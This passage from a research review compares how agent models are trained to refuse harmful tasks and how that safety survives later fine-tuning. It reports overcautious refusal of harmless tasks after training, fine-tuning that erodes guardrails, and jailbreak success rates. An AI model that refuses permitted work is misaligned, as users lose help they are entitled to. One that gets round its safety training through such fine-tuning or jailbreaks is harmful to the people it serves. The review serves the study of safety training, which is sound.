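| Model | Harmful tasks refused, original | With refusal prompt | After AgentAlign | Harmless task score, original | Harmless task score, after | Harmless tasks refused, after |
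|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0% | 0.6% | 79.5% | 69.1% | 63.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.6% | 44.3% | 85.8% | 53.4% | 64.2% | 5.7% |
| Functionary Small | 52.8% | 61.4% | 88.6% | 45.9% | 53.5% | 12.5% |

These large gains in refusals came with little loss of ability. Ministral's score on harmless tasks fell, but it fully completed as many of them as before (35.8%). Qwen fully completed more than twice as many (36.4%, up from 16.5%), probably because the completed tasks in the training data taught it to use tools better. Prompting the original Qwen to reason before each action worked slightly better, so the improvement may have little to do with safety.

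The main warning sign is that Functionary's refusal rate on harmless tasks rose from 0.6% to 12.5% after training. It also refused more harmful tasks than the other models after training, so some of its added caution was probably indiscriminate. The trained models were still fairly capable when they did attempt a harmful task, earning about half the available credit, so the protection came mainly from refusing the task.

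AgentHarm has its own hand-written tasks and simulated tools, so the results show transfer to another benchmark. They are weaker evidence of transfer to unfamiliar tools, because AgentHarm's tools may resemble those in the training data. The overall refusal rates also combine new tools with familiar kinds, and tasks longer than the training chains with shorter ones. A cleaner test would hold out whole groups of tools, train only on short chains, and test on longer ones.

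The baselines in the table are prompts, so the comparison can't show how much better agent data is than the same number of chat refusals. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B suggest an advantage for agent data, since Zhang and colleagues made the model much safer without stopping harmless calls, while the recipe in *Before Retrieval Begins* broke its tool use. But one run used 18,749 rows and the other 160, so the amount of data could explain the difference as much as the type.

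#### Other agent datasets

ToolSafety, which Xie and colleagues released in 2025, is about as large. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes it as 15,569 conversations between a user, an assistant and real-world tools, covering situations where an agent should refuse or take care. Nawal and colleagues add that its training data includes direct harm, indirect harm and multi-step tasks. ToolSafety is broader than AgentAlign's refusals of harmful user requests, since an agent can encounter harm partway through a task.

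*Who Tests the Testers?* uses ToolSafety as a test set. Only 6,234 conversations passed a filter that required a tool call and a valid description of the tool. This count is weak evidence about the dataset's quality, because a conversation in which the assistant refuses immediately would also fail the filter. The researchers then drew 50 cases from each of four domains and graded the agent's calls directly. This evaluation doesn't measure how well a model trained on ToolSafety handles tools outside it.

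A third dataset, from *ToolSafe* (2026), comes closer to the split needed to answer such a question. It labels individual tool calls as safe, controversial or clearly unsafe. The training set comes from AgentAlign and three domains of another agent benchmark, and the test set comes from seven other domains of that benchmark, along with AgentHarm and AgentDojo's prompt-injection tasks. The data is used to train and test a separate guard model that checks proposed calls, so it doesn't show whether the agent itself would learn to refuse. Researchers studying refusal training could still use the same split and add harmless tasks from the held-out domains.

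### Whether safety training survives helpfulness training

Developers usually keep training a model after safety training, for example to make it more useful, and customers may train it on their own data. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness, and found that on average 84% of the safety gain remained.

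The tasks come from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the results of tool calls. They are mostly non-adversarial, so acting safely usually doesn't mean refusing. In one, a user asks to increase the dose of a patient's medicine but doesn't specify the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B originally picked a dose and changed the patient's record, but after safety training it asked the user for the dose.

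To build the training data, Plaut ran 27 models on the tasks and had judge models score each run from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. He used pairs of runs whose scores differed by at least 2 points as DPO data. He trained four open-weight models on half the tasks, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with three random splits. A different judge scored the tests, so a model couldn't do well just by learning the training judges' quirks.

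Write $S$ for safety training, $H$ for helpfulness training, and $S,H$ for one followed by the other. The persistence of safety is

$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}$$

If the average safety score is 2.6 after safety training alone, 1.2 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.4 after both, the persistence is (2.4 − 1.2) / (2.6 − 1.2), or about 86%. A persistence of 100% means the later training didn't reduce safety, and 0% means it undid the safety training entirely. The baseline is a model trained only for helpfulness, so persistence isn't quite the share of the improvement over the original model that remains.

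Persistence ranged from 64% to 105% across the four models and two strengths of DPO, though the value above 100% is probably noise. When the order was reversed, almost none of the helpfulness gain remained after safety training, with average persistence of 4% to 11%.

DPO usually penalises movement away from the model it starts from, which in the second stage was already safe. Plaut argues that this penalty can't explain the result, because the first stage had the same kind of penalty and still changed the model far more. His argument is fair, but the helpfulness training may simply have been weak, an explanation he says he is sceptical of but hasn't ruled out.

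The models' helpfulness scores make the explanation hard to dismiss. After both stages, the models were safer than those trained only for helpfulness, but also much less helpful. Across all the training runs, changes in safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated (linear fit, $R^2 = 0.77$), and training for both at once followed the same trend. Further training to restore the lost helpfulness might have removed much of the safety. A fair test would be to continue the second stage until the two kinds of model were equally helpful, then compare their safety.

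An agent that refuses every task usually gets full marks for safety and none for helpfulness, so some of what persisted may be reluctance to act. But agents could score 3 on both measures by gathering information before acting, and GPT-5.1 scored well on both.

Plaut cites three 2025 studies of harmful requests in which agents instead became less safe, including work by Hahm and colleagues on training meant to improve agents' abilities. He presents his own result as separate evidence that doesn't contradict these studies, which seems right. Asking for a missing dose can make an agent both safer and more useful, whereas training an agent to complete more tasks directly conflicts with refusing some of them.

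### When later data resembles the safety data

Safety training seems to survive later training much less well in chat models. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 base models on ordinary chat data mixed with up to 7,774 harmful prompts and Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies to them. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on other data and measured the share of harmful replies.

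The 7-billion-parameter model trained on all the safety data gave harmful replies 3.3% of the time. This rose to 32.3% after training on about 52,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. A model with the same Alpaca training but no safety data reached 55.3%. By Plaut's formula, 44% of the protection remained (23 of 52 percentage points). The figure was 50% after training on SAMSum, a dataset of conversation summaries. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it was 29% with Alpaca and 42% with SAMSum. All four figures are far below 84%, but the models, tasks, training methods and measures differ so much that the gap has no single explanation.

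Hsiung and colleagues mainly wanted to know which safety data has a lasting effect. They ran the prompts and replies through a model without safety training and compared its final activations for the safety data with those for the later training data. They built safety sets from the examples most similar to the later data, the least similar examples, and a random selection. The table shows the share of harmful replies from models trained on 5,000 safety examples.

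| Model and later training | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, none | 16.7% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

Models whose safety data was least similar to the later training data usually stayed safer, by up to 10.33 percentage points according to the paper's summary. This plausibly happens for the same reason that refusals spread to harmless prompts resembling harmful ones. If the later data produces activations similar to those produced by harmful prompts, training the model to answer it may also make the model more willing to answer the harmful prompts.

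The effect looks real but small. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the harmful-reply rate for the most similar set was already about 6 points higher before any later training, which accounts for much of the 10-point gap on SAMSum. When the researchers deliberately trained the smaller model on harmful answers, the result for 5,000 examples was reversed, with 67.0% harmful replies for the most similar set and 69.7% for the least similar. This contradicts their statement that the least similar data consistently did better.

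Plaut's experiment also does not fit well with a simple rule that later training erases more of the safety gain when its prompts resemble those in the safety data. Both of his training stages used the same tasks, so their prompts were very similar, yet most of the safety gain remained. Similarity may matter mainly when the safety data trains the model to refuse and the later data trains it to answer.

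Keeping some safety data in the later mixture is a stronger option than choosing dissimilar safety data. When Hsiung and colleagues made safety examples from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* 3% of the later data, the fully safety-trained smaller model gave harmful replies 21.7% of the time after training on Alpaca, down from 32.3%, and 2.7% after SAMSum, down from 29.7%. These reductions are mostly much larger than the differences between similar and dissimilar sets. The model's usefulness on the later task hardly changed, but the researchers didn't measure over-refusal, so part of the gain may come from general caution.

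### Changing the objective of the later training

Developers can also change how they train on the later data. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six objectives on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity tasks, using LoRA on chat models that already had safety training. Besides SFT, DPO and ORPO, they tested three less familiar methods:

- Conditional fine-tuning adds a control marker to the prompt, so that the model can associate safer or less safe behaviour with different markers.
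- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for some undesirable behaviour, such as faulty reasoning, to half the training prompts. The aim is to stop the model from showing that behaviour when nobody asks for it.
- KL regularisation penalises changes in the model's predictions relative to a frozen copy.

The researchers tested the models with five prompt-based jailbreaks. Attack success rates were similar across training objectives after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training. The researchers report that the rates diverged at 200,000 tokens and above, with SFT and DPO models becoming the most vulnerable. On Llama 3.1 8B trained on school maths, attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time after 800,000 tokens with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting kept much more of the benefit of the maths training, with 73.5% accuracy compared with ORPO's 60.0%.

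The averages over all amounts of training give much weaker support for choosing an objective on safety grounds. On maths, ORPO had the lowest average attack success rate (6.8%), but SFT (8.5%) did better than inoculation prompting (10.1%) and KL regularisation (11.5%). On the other three tasks, every objective fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. Averaging could hide a difference that appears only late in training, but these results still don't fit the claim that SFT and DPO were consistently more vulnerable across tasks.

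ORPO's advantage may also come partly from its data. The researchers included unsafe replies among the rejected answers for both ORPO and DPO, so these runs continued some safety training while SFT did not. DPO did worse than ORPO despite this shared training, which suggests that the objective matters too. However, the paper's DPO formula leaves out the frozen reference model. If the code follows the formula, the comparison is weak evidence about standard DPO.

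All five jailbreaks were chat prompts. A model could still refuse in writing after this kind of training but start making harmful tool calls, as models already do in the same turn as a refusal. To check for this, researchers would need to repeat the web-tool test from *Before Retrieval Begins* after the later training and count both harmful and harmless calls.
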